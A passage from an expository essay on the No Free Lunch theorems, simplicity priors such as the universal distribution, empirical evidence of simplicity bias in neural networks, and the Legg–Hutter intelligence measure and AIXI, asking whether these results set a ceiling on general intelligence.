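A more important assumption is that only new observations count. Many real search methods keep no record of where they have looked and check the same option again, but Wolpert and Macready ignore these repeats when they compare methods. If repeats counted as looks, the methods would no longer be equal. A forgetful searcher who opened box A twice would find a coin on only four of the eight problems. Similarly, the learning theorem ignores cases that the learner has already seen. A forager who remembers the friend's advice and guesses the rest gets one of the four mushrooms wrong on average, while one who forgets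 it and guesses everything gets two wrong. A good memory is therefore an advantage that the theorems leave out. Wolpert leaves it out deliberately, because repeating known answers is usually not what we want to measure. Most learning theory does count the cases already seen, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, and this is one reason it can guarantee that some learners do better than others.

These theorems don't count computing time. A searcher who thinks for a century before each look ranks equally with one who decides at once if both find equally good values in the same number of looks. The searcher also can't use any information about the problem except the values of the options already visited. Wolpert and Macready therefore exclude branch and bound, which uses the values of partly finished solutions. For the same reason, the theorems wouldn't cover a driver who had a list of petrol prices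 for the whole town.

The learning theorem holds when a guess is scored simply as right or wrong, but it can fail under other scoring rules. Suppose the true answer is 0 or 1, a learner may guess any number from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the truth. Always answering 1/2 gives a penalty of 1/4 every time. Always answering 1 gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 1/2, so the learner that always answers 1/2 does better over all problems. Wolpert accepts exceptions of this sort and calls them free lunches.

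Wolpert and Macready extend their theorem to problems that change between looks. Apart from the first look, all methods are again equal if we average over every way the problem could change, but they may differ if it changes in one known way. For example, suppose every petrol station in a long row switches each night to the price its left-hand neighbour charged that day. A driver who moves one station to the right each day will see the same price every time, while a driver who takes another route won't.

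The remaining assumption is that every problem counts equally. This assumption makes the seen values useless as a guide to the unseen ones, so both average-case theorems depend on it or on something with the same effect. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, explain that search methods are also equal on average over a smaller set of problems if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that reshuffling which option has which value, in any problem in the set, always gives a problem that is also in the set. Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs and doesn't claim that real problems follow it. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts that the conservation law is true but argues that it is relevant only in a uniformly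 random universe.

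## What changes when some problems are more likely than others

Suppose the person who fills boxes A, B and C in order always puts a coin in every box after the first one that gets a coin. Only four of the eight arrangements can then occur: 000, 001, 011 and 111, where the digits give the contents of A, B and C in order. If these four are equally likely and a searcher may open one box, the choice of box now matters. C holds a coin in three cases out of four, B in two and A in one. When all eight arrangements were equally likely, each box held a coin half the time.

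### The match between a method and the world

In symbols, a method's expected result is

Σ P(f) × r(a, f),

where r(a, f) is the result of method a on problem f, and P(f) is the chance of meeting that problem. Wolpert points out that this is an *inner product*, which means that we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products. One list describes how the method performs and contains nothing about which problems are likely. The other describes which problems are likely and contains nothing about the method. For the boxes, with 1 for finding a coin and 0 for not finding one, the lists are:

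| Contents of A, B, C | Chance | Open A | Open B | Open C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Expected result* | | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The other four arrangements have no chance of occurring, so they add nothing. A method does well if its good results fall on likely problems, and Wolpert calls such a method "aligned" with the distribution. His formula for learning is similar, except that the learner's guesses have to match the rules that are still likely given the data.

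Every distribution over problems therefore has its own ceiling, which is the highest expected result that any method achieves on it:

max over a of Σ P(f) × r(a, f).

With one look at the boxes, nobody, however intelligent, can exceed a success rate of 3/4, because one arrangement in four contains no coin. Under the uniform distribution all methods tie, so the ceiling is the 1/2 that blind guessing achieves. If the person filling the boxes follows the habit with probability w and otherwise tosses a coin for each box, opening C is still the best choice, and it succeeds with probability 1/2 + w/4.

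Learners benefit from the habit as well. Suppose somebody opens B and asks a learner to guess what is in the other two boxes. If B holds a coin, C does too, and A may or may not hold one. If B is empty, so is A, and C may or may not hold a coin. The best learner gets a quarter of its guesses wrong on average, because B tells it what is in one of the boxes but doesn't help it predict the other. When all eight arrangements are equally likely, it gets half of them wrong.

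Picking boxes at random gives the average result of all the available methods, so the best method must beat random search unless all the methods do equally well.

### When every method still ties

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that when all problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The set 001, 010 and 100 is closed because reordering the boxes always gives an arrangement already in the set. The set with the habit isn't closed, because swapping boxes B and C turns 001 into 010, which the habit rules out.

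In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint worked out how rare closed sets are. Reshuffling the boxes never changes the number of coins, so a closed set that contains one arrangement with two coins must contain all of them. The eight arrangements of three boxes fall into four groups, with no coins, one, two or three, and a closed set contains all or none of each group. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, not counting the empty one, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 sets, or about 6%. With four boxes, 31 of 65,535 sets are closed, and with eight, 511 of more than 10⁷⁷.

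This doesn't prove much on its own, because nobody's problems come from a set drawn at random, and Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the closed sets might be the important ones. Their better argument against this is that in most real searches some options are neighbours, and neighbours tend to have similar values. On a map of a mountain range, for example, adjacent squares might never differ in height by more than a hundred metres, though the highest peak is thousands of metres above the lowest valley. Shuffling the squares could put the peak next to the valley, so the set of maps with gentle slopes is not closed, and a climber who follows the slope can hope to do better than one who wanders at random.

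Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that when problems are not equally likely, all methods tie if and only if any two problems that are reshuffled versions of each other have the same probability. So a distribution can be far from uniform and still give no method an advantage. For example, if all three boxes are empty 70% of the time, and a single coin is in A, B or C 10% of the time each, no box is a better choice than another. But a distribution picked at random has zero probability of meeting the condition exactly.

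When the condition fails, methods are guaranteed to differ on some measure of performance, but it might not be the one we care about. Suppose the only arrangements are 011 and 100, and they are equally likely. A searcher with one look finds a coin half the time, whichever box it opens. With two looks, opening A and B always finds a coin, while opening B and C finds one only half the time. Igel and Toussaint write that breaking the condition allows a "free appetizer", which may be only a small advantage.

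### Giving simple problems more weight

A popular way to be fair to all kinds of problem without assuming that learning is hopeless is to use a distribution that gives more weight to simple problems. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long. Most objects are like the coin tosses. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, so a uniform distribution gives nearly all its weight to problems without any pattern to find.

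The *universal distribution*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, halves the weight of a problem for every extra bit in its shortest program. A problem with a 20-bit shortest program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit shortest program. We would get roughly the same distribution by tossing coins to write programs at random and recording which problem each one produced.

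Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that under a distribution of this kind some learner has an average error below one half on cases it hasn't seen. Their proof uses a learner that checks for only one pattern. If every example so far has the label 1, it predicts 1 for the rest, and otherwise it uses any method that does at least as well as chance. The rule "always 1" is so simple that its weight never falls below some fixed amount, however many cases there are, while rules that begin with a long run of 1s and then change have less and less weight. The learner's average error is therefore slightly below one half. An error of 49.999% would satisfy this result, which Lattimore and Hutter call "extremely weak".

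They also have a much stronger result about a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits its examples. If the rule to be learned has complexity K, there are n cases, and the learner is given a small fraction θ of them, its error on the rest is at most about 2K/(nθ), ignoring some constants. For a rule of 1,000 bits, a million cases and a 10% sample, that is about 2%. The examples must be well spread, though. Suppose the cases are the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first digit. A learner given only the first eight will probably label every case 0 and get the other eight wrong. Choosing the examples by tossing a coin avoids this. Also, no program can carry out the method exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable.

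Simplicity helps less in search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) shows that search methods differ in performance under the universal distribution once there are enough options. A coin in box 1 is easier to describe than one in box 738,201, so it is more likely, although each arrangement is a reshuffled version of the other. But the expected number of looks needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options, as it does for random search, so the gain is at most a constant factor.

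This happens because a problem can be both simple and hard to search. Suppose one of a million boxes holds a coin. Stating which one takes only about 20 bits, so all these problems are fairly simple, but an empty box gives almost no clue to where the coin is. If every position is equally likely, any searcher will open half the boxes on average. Problems like this keep a fixed share of the universal distribution's weight, however many boxes there are, and they raise the average search time for every method.

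Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of this. In a related proof, a search method with a 100-bit description must check a minimum share of the options, but that share might be only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With a trillion options, that is far less than one option, so in practice it is no limit. Under the theorem, one method can still be enormously faster than another. The theorem also concerns finding the best option, and many searchers would be satisfied with a good one.

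### Evidence from real data

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson argue that the problems people actually work on are simple in this sense, and that neural networks are also biased toward simple answers.

The first part of their case is that real data compress well. An ordinary compression program shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and one of recorded speech to 8.4 gigabytes. When they shuffled the data before compressing it, the compressed sizes rose to 837 megabytes and 9.7 gigabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data. The chance of a uniformly random dataset compressing as well as the reviews did is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. They also used trained neural networks to compress the labels in tables and image collections, since a network that predicts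 labels well leaves less information to store. Most of the labels took up far less space than they would have uncompressed.

The second part concerns networks used on data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column. They then trained a network designed for photographs on these pictures. The network predicted the labels well, even though neighbouring columns in a table needn't be related in the way neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually are. A mathematical bound based only on how far they could compress the trained network accounted for most of its accuracy.

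They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences produced by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 might have learned the bias from human writing, so they repeated the experiment with untrained GPT-2 models, whose internal settings were random. These also produced simple strings, such as the same symbol ten times, far more often than complicated ones.

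Finally, they ask whether a person has to choose the right method for each problem, as people often infer from the No Free Lunch theorems. Suppose a computer tries 100 million models on 20,000 test cases and keeps the best. They calculate a 99% probability that luck makes the winner look better than it is by less than 3.4 percentage points. This assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases.

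*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives similar evidence from yes-or-no rules for strings of seven bits. Neural networks did better than chance on the simple rules. Since their average error over all the rules has to be one half, they must do worse than chance on some complicated rules, but there are so many of those that the networks can be only slightly worse than chance on each. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that language models trained only to complete text can forecast a series of measurements about as well as models built for forecasting.

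*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers another kind of structure, where some inputs are much more common than others. The textbook theorem applies to a learner that has seen at most half of all possible inputs, and the number of possible photographs is astronomical. But if a small share of the possible inputs makes up nearly everything the learner encounters, the amount of data it needs depends roughly on the size of that share. The paper proves a new No Free Lunch theorem for inputs that are not equally likely, so some problems remain out of reach, but the limit is much less severe.

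Few people will be surprised that Amazon reviews are not random noise. The experiments with tables and untrained networks are more informative, because they suggest that one bias suits many unrelated problems. They can't show how far this extends, because people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a related possibility, that some of the simplicity comes from how we classify things and put datasets together rather than from the world itself. It also criticises the habit of calling some mathematical property simplicity and then treating a preference for it as an application of Occam's razor.

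### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert accepts that some methods do better than others in practice because real problems are not uniformly distributed, but he denies that this gives anyone a reason to prefer a particular method. Suppose we know only that the boxes follow either the habit above or its reverse, in which coins always fill the earlier boxes first and the possible arrangements are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Under the reverse habit, A is the best box to open and C is the worst. If both habits are equally likely, A, B and C each hold a coin half the time, so a searcher with one look can't do better than chance without knowing which habit it is.

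Wolpert also has a theorem about all possible distributions over problems. If we average a method's score over all of these distributions with equal weight, then by symmetry every problem also gets equal weight. Each method's average score therefore equals its score under the uniform distribution, where all methods tie. So a method that does better than another under some distributions must do correspondingly worse under the rest. He concludes that the uniform distribution is the average case, and that anyone who recommends a method has to show that the real distribution suits it.

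The theorem limits what a fixed method can achieve, but it doesn't limit the ceiling in the same way. With one look, the best possible success rate is 3/4 under either habit. A searcher who always opens C averages 1/2 over the two habits, but one who knows the habit succeeds 3/4 of the time under both. Averaging over distributions therefore doesn't lower the ceiling to chance, but no single method can reach the ceiling under every distribution without information about which one it faces.

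Wolpert makes a similar reply to Lattimore and Hutter. He argues that they assume a distribution that explicitly gives more weight to short programs, then show that some methods do better under it. That result, he says, is consistent with the No Free Lunch theorems. Lattimore and Hutter admit that their distribution is a bias, but call it a universal one because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another.

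Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter, now also concede that the length of a description depends on the language, and that with a suitable language any distribution can count as a preference for simplicity. They prove that if all sequences of problems are equally likely, we can't learn the right bias from past problems, because even complete knowledge of them gives no information about the next one. Somebody who had opened ten thousand sets of boxes and found the same pattern in all of them would still have to treat all eight arrangements in the next set as equally likely.

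Their alternative is to prefer what is *accessible*, meaning methods and hypotheses that we can specify briefly given all the information we already have. A program that contained next year's football results would predict them better than any of us, but we have no way of writing it. They argue that we should aim to do nearly as well as any method we could plausibly use. This seems sensible, and it avoids having to define simplicity. But it doesn't prove that accessible methods will work tomorrow, so Wolpert could still call that an assumption.

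### Guarantees that depend on a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has put the burden of proof in the wrong place. His average over distributions treats all distributions alike, and we can ask why it should, just as we asked why all problems should count equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to talk about the probability of a whole learning problem. If that probability is somebody's degree of belief, there is no good reason for it to be uniform. If it is an objective chance, Wolpert would have to explain what process in the universe generates learning problems at random.

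Their own answer is that many standard learning methods take two inputs. One is the data and the other is a *model*, which here means a list of the rules that the user is willing to consider. The common procedure known as empirical risk minimisation picks the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If the list has M rules and there are n examples, drawn independently from the same source as future cases, the expected error is higher than that of the best rule on the list by at most

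√(ln M / 2n).

For a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever the true problem is. By the same mathematics, a procedure that picked the rule with the most mistakes would end up close to the worst rule on the list. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the methods it chooses among, and anti-cross-validation has the opposite one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think it is misleading to call the two equally justified.

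This can be true even though the two procedures tie on average over all problems, partly because the guarantee compares a procedure only with the rules on its list. When there are vastly more cases than examples and the labels are random, practically every rule on any list of reasonable length is wrong about half the time. The best and worst rules are then almost equally accurate, so both guarantees hold but neither is useful. Wolpert also objects that such guarantees include cases already seen, so we can't turn them into claims about unseen cases alone without assuming something about the distribution over problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that in practice the error rate is often almost the same whether or not seen cases are included.

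The list also sets an upper limit on performance, since a learner that must choose from it can never do better than the best rule on it. A longer list may contain a better rule, and the number of examples needed grows slowly with the list's length. Going from a million rules to a trillion only doubles ln M, so twice as many examples are enough to keep the same guarantee.

None of this determines which list we should use. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), which builds on Sterkenburg and Grünwald's analysis, states that no model has an absolute justification, meaning one that holds in every situation. If we choose a list because similar lists have worked before, we face Hume's problem again, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept.

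## The highest score on a universal measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence includes every computable environment, with more weight on the simple ones, rather than starting from a list of rules that somebody has chosen. The resulting score has a maximum, which is reached by an agent called AIXI.

### The Legg–Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Games, puzzles and exams can all take this form. One simple environment in the paper gives a reward whenever the agent switches between "up" and "down", and each available reward is half the size of the last. An agent that records the rewards for pairs of actions will find this pattern, but one that records only the rewards for single actions won't.

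The score of an agent a is

Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(a, e),

where the sum runs over every computable environment e. V(a, e) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. K(e) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight, as in the universal distribution. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same share. The environments may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

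IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a low score because it does extremely well in one fairly complicated environment, which has little weight, and badly in nearly all the simple ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below the agent that only records how much reward single actions have brought. They don't know how a human would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wonder whether some learning programs might do about as well as a human.

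No agent can score more than 1. If somebody writes a program by tossing coins, the chance of getting a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, which is also that program's weight in the formula. The coding rules ensure that no program is the beginning of another, so the coins can produce at most one program, and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. Since no agent can get a total reward of more than 1 in any environment, the weighted sum can't exceed 1 either. Leike and Hutter point out that it must be strictly less than 1, because one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does. If that environment had a weight of 1/1000, for example, no agent could score more than 0.999.

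### AIXI and the top of the scale

The agent AIXI has, by definition, the highest Legg–Hutter score. A simplified calculation with only two worlds, each with two doors and two rounds, shows how it chooses. In the first world, which has weight 1/2, a reward of 1/2 is behind the left door in both rounds. In the second, which has weight 1/4, the same reward is behind the right door in both rounds.

| Strategy | Reward in first world | Reward in second world | Score |
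|---|---|---|---|
| Try left, switch if empty | 1 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Try right, switch if empty | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

An agent that knew which world it was in could score 3/4. Without that knowledge, the best possible score is 5/8, which an agent gets by trying the likelier door first and learning from the result. AIXI does the same with all computable environments at once. At each step it gives less weight to environments that fit the history badly, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter derived their score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so AIXI comes first, as expected.

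AIXI has the highest weighted average score, but other strategies can do better in some environments. In the second world above, trying right first does better than the strategy with the highest weighted average. Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins the note, except on the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. An intelligent player will say "Yes" and die, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter don't count this against the intelligent player, who made the better choice given what anybody could have known.

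No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so the highest score a program can reach may be lower than AIXI's. Legg and Hutter argue that the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to their score, because it doesn't weight environments equally. But they concede that a similar theorem might limit computable agents. They knew of none in 2007, and they note that if one existed and humans scored above the limit, human minds would have to contain something incomputable.

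### How a finite table gets close to AIXI

Leike and Hutter rule out a lower ceiling of this sort. In their version of the score, later rewards count for less, so an agent that copies AIXI for long enough scores almost as high as AIXI, whatever it does afterward.

Suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before. Everything after the twentieth step then counts for about a millionth of the total. If the environment can send only two different signals at each step, the agent could face about a million situations during those twenty steps. A table with a million entries can list AIXI's choice in each of them, and an agent that follows the table will score within a millionth of AIXI. The table must be bigger if later rewards count for more. If each reward counts 99% as much as the one before, the same accuracy takes about 1,375 steps and a table with around 10⁴¹⁴ entries, far more than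 the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Any finite table can be written into a program, so computable agents can get as close to the highest score as we like, though none reaches it. But no single program can produce the right table for every number of steps, because such a program would compute AIXI, which is incomputable.

Legg and Hutter accept that a table can be called intelligent, though this may seem wrong. They care only about how well an agent performs, not whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic list of answers. The table covers every history the agent might meet, so an agent following it would appear to learn from experience just as AIXI does.

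### No computable predictor is best everywhere

Computable agents can get close to the highest weighted average score, but every one of them fails completely in some environment. Legg (2006) proves this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* for programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such program, we can build a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the one the program predicts.

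Suppose a program first predicts 0, then always predicts that the last digit will repeat, and each digit in the sequence is the opposite of its prediction. The first digit is 1, so the program predicts 1 next, and the second digit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the program gets every digit wrong, although a small child could continue the pattern.

The same construction defeats much better predictors. A computer can generate the sequence from the predictor's own program and a short instruction to reverse each answer, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Predicting at random doesn't help much. If each digit of the sequence is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, the predictor does no better than coin tosses.

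In Legg's definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Every simple predictor fails to learn some simple sequence. This implies Legg's main theorem, that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. To learn every sequence that a million-bit program can generate, a predictor must itself be a program of roughly a million bits, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

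Such predictors exist. One runs every program of up to a million bits side by side and predicts using the first that agrees with the data. Some programs get stuck and never produce another digit, so the predictor has to be given the number of programs to wait for. That number takes about a million bits to write down, and no general method can calculate it.

The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's prediction method, which AIXI uses, because the method is incomputable, so no program can compute its predictions in order to reverse them. The argument is also compatible with the near-perfect tables, because a sequence on which a very complex predictor fails may itself be so complex that it has almost no weight in the score.

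How much this matters depends on how long the difficult sequences take to compute. Legg also proves that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit, at least from some point on, can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For the 300th digit, that limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, so the result covers any sequence that a physical computer could keep producing for long. But the predictor is far too slow to use, since it tries all programs up to length n for about 2ⁿ steps each. Any predictor fast enough to use still fails on some sequence that a computer can generate about as fast, because the computer can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, which adds almost no time.

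Legg thinks the results also apply to agents, since choosing an action requires predicting its rewards. He also shows that beyond some complexity, which he puts on the order of 1,000 bits, no consistent system of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but by the main theorem such a predictor can't have one. Legg concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The result doesn't limit how powerful such predictors can be.

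The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used the opposite-sequence argument to show that there is no cleverest learning machine. Given any machine, we can build a second that starts by predicting the sequence that defeats the first. If the data ever differ from that sequence, the second machine copies the first from then on. It can learn everything the first can and one more sequence, but the same argument gives a sequence that defeats it too.

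*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves a series of results like this without assuming any distribution over problems. For some kinds of learning, every method has another that learns everything the first does and more. For others, every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first one fails. In each case the failures also far outnumber the successes. The simplest case is predicting arbitrary infinite sequences of digits. If a method makes no mistakes after the first N digits, those digits and the method together determine the whole sequence. There are only as many finite strings of digits as whole numbers, so a method can learn at most that many sequences, and the sequences it can't learn form a larger infinity.

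The learner still fails even if some mistakes are allowed. Belot uses a game in which two players take turns adding digits to a sequence. Suppose a method succeeds if its mistakes become rarer and rarer. A player who wants it to fail can keep adding stretches of digits that the method predicts wrongly, each at least as long as everything before it. After every such stretch, the method has been wrong at least half the time, whatever the other player does.

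Belot's results show that we can't escape the No Free Lunch idea just by refusing to average over all problems. But nearly all infinite sequences have no pattern that a program could describe, and failing to predict them is no more a flaw than failing to predict coin tosses. His results for computable sequences are more relevant to a ceiling on intelligence. They imply that no computable method learns everything that other computable methods can, but they don't limit how much one method can learn.

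### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so theorists choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can imitate all others. The choice has little effect on Kolmogorov complexity, because a translation program of fixed length can convert one machine's programs into another's. It also has little effect on Solomonoff's method of prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a fixed amount. Legg and Hutter expected the scores of highly intelligent agents to change little too, at least among simple reference machines.

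Leike and Hutter prove that nothing guarantees this for agents that act. Suppose AIXI goes left first, in an environment where going left leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. This environment is computable, so some reference machine gives it 99.9% of the weight. Scored with that machine, AIXI gets at most 0.001, while any agent that goes right first gets at least 0.999.

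An AIXI built on a bad machine can also do badly on an ordinary score. Leike and Hutter imagine a machine that gives heavy weight to a world where any departure from some fixed routine brings zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it, and so never learns whether departing would really end the rewards. If the routine gets every third digit of a sequence right, AIXI gets only a third of the digits, while random guessing would get half. With the right choice of machine, the same construction puts any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as near the top of the intelligence scale as we like.

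For agents with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which all agents get the same score. Each of its programs begins with a string of digits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every scrambling counts equally, so what the agent does makes no difference to its expected reward. This is a No Free Lunch result in which simple programs still count for more than complex ones. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard proves a related result for a version of the score that uses machines with finitely many states. Roughly, if all machines of the same size count equally and none ever returns to an earlier state, nothing an agent has seen helps it predict what comes next.

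These machines are contrived, and an obvious response is to ban them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion that we might pick the machine with the fewest internal states. We could also require short translations to and from an ordinary machine, but some bad machines would meet that requirement. For example, one makes AIXI follow a routine until its expected reward falls below 1/1000. A ten-bit translation is enough for this machine to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction is longer because it has to contain the routine, but it is still short if the routine is short. Someone also has to decide which machine counts as ordinary. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to define a natural machine mathematically, which failed because the average it relied on doesn't exist.

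*AI Evaluation* (2014) attributes the problem to the very small environments, which have most of the weight and differ from machine to machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which studies scores with any set of weights on environments, also calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

Whichever reference machine we choose, the score still has a maximum below 1, and a version of AIXI attains it. But an agent that scores near the maximum on one machine may score near the minimum on another, so it makes little sense to call AIXI the most intelligent possible agent without saying which machine we mean.

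### AIXI as an endpoint

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still describe AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. They expect a superintelligence to fall somewhere between humans and AIXI. They use the Legg–Hutter score as a guide to what that means, but do not propose calculating it for real systems.

Their main argument is the breadth of AIXI's range. If a computer could in principle simulate everything physical, the computable environments cover every situation that could arise in our universe, including those involving other people and machines. A specialised system such as a large neural network may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but as the tests become more varied, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually, provided both have the same data. Some critics object that performance in all computable worlds isn't what we care about. Genewein and colleagues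 answer that we could give more weight to tasks that interest humans, but that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the guarantees.

They accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest that training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible may solve the problem. This seems reasonable for a system that predicts, but less convincing for one that acts, because the AIXI in Leike and Hutter's example never collects the data that would correct it.

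According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows, because it explores whenever it expects the information to be useful enough. Leike and Hutter object that this expectation comes from AIXI's initial weights, so bad weights can prevent the exploration that would reveal the mistake. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) had described AIXI as converging to optimal performance wherever a general agent could. Leike and Hutter reply that the theorems that establish this sort of convergence don't apply to the class of all computable environments.

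Forcing an agent to explore more is also risky, because if some mistakes are permanent, no agent can find out everything safely. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which eventually does nearly as well, on average over time, as any agent could from the position it is in. But by then it may have fallen into a trap, and it will take actions that it expects to be disastrous in order to learn their effects.

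Genewein and colleagues list other weaknesses of AIXI. It models only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it can't represent itself as part of the world or account for the possibility of meeting another AIXI. They report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this. Programs can approximate AIXI increasingly closely, but with brute-force methods even steady improvement would need rapidly growing computing power. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text is a limited approximation of the same ideal, and that adding planning might take current methods beyond the human level, though they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.

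### A rival bound and a scale with no top

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the problem with reference machines affects every theory of intelligent software. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, he compares the idea of a software mind in a hardware body to Descartes' idea of a soul in a physical body. What a program does depends on the machine that runs it, so we can't say how intelligent the program is on its own.

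Bennett instead treats an agent as part of its environment and describes only what it does. A task is a set of situations together with the correct responses to them. Several policies may fit the examples seen so far, and Bennett's ideal learner chooses the "weakest", the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. Two programs of different lengths that behave identically are equally weak, so the choice doesn't depend on how a policy is written. He argues that if every task is equally likely, the weakest policy that fits is the most likely to be right on new cases. An agent then reaches the upper bound on intelligence by choosing the weakest policy that fits, using whichever set of basic distinctions allows the weakest policies.

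This bound doesn't depend on a choice of reference machine, but it does depend on two other choices. The distinctions we use to describe the world determine what counts as a single task, and Bennett assumes a uniform distribution over tasks, on the grounds that any other would mean the environment favored some goals over others. Wolpert's critics question the same sort of assumption in the No Free Lunch theorems. Real systems also can't reach the bound, because they can make only finitely many distinctions. Bennett takes his results to suggest that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than people have supposed, but they don't show how far the limit is above the human level.

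In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objects that easy environments count for more than difficult ones in the Legg–Hutter score. He instead arranges environments into sets of increasing difficulty and measures an agent by the most difficult set it can pass.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) examines another of Hibbard's measures, which uses a game between predictors and evaders. An evader tries to produce digits that the predictor won't predict. We rate a predictor by how fast the running times grow for the evaders it can beat. Beating every evader whose running time grows like 2ⁿ earns a higher rating than beating every evader whose running time grows like n². The paper describes Hibbard's own way of comparing growth rates as somewhat arbitrary and surveys several others.

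For computable predictors, a scale like this has no top. Any such predictor loses to an evader that runs the predictor's program and reverses its answers. But Legg notes that his short, slow predictor still works if we replace its limit of 2ⁿ steps with any faster-growing computable limit. A predictor with a high enough limit will therefore beat the first predictor's evader. This new predictor has its own evader, which a still slower predictor can beat, and so on without end. All of these predictors score below 1 on the Legg–Hutter scale.

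## Whether the theorems put a limit on general intelligence

Agents can differ enormously on the Legg–Hutter score because it gives simple environments more weight. Some writers treat all problems alike instead, and infer from the No Free Lunch theorems that general intelligence cannot exist. Their argument runs like this:

1. General intelligence is good performance over all possible problems.
2. Over all possible problems, no method performs better than any other.
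3. So no mind is generally intelligent, and none can rise above the level that all methods share.

The premise about methods is the theorem, and it is true if "over all possible problems" means an average that counts every problem equally and ignores cases already seen. The argument therefore depends on whether intelligence is average performance in this sense, and on what would follow if it were.

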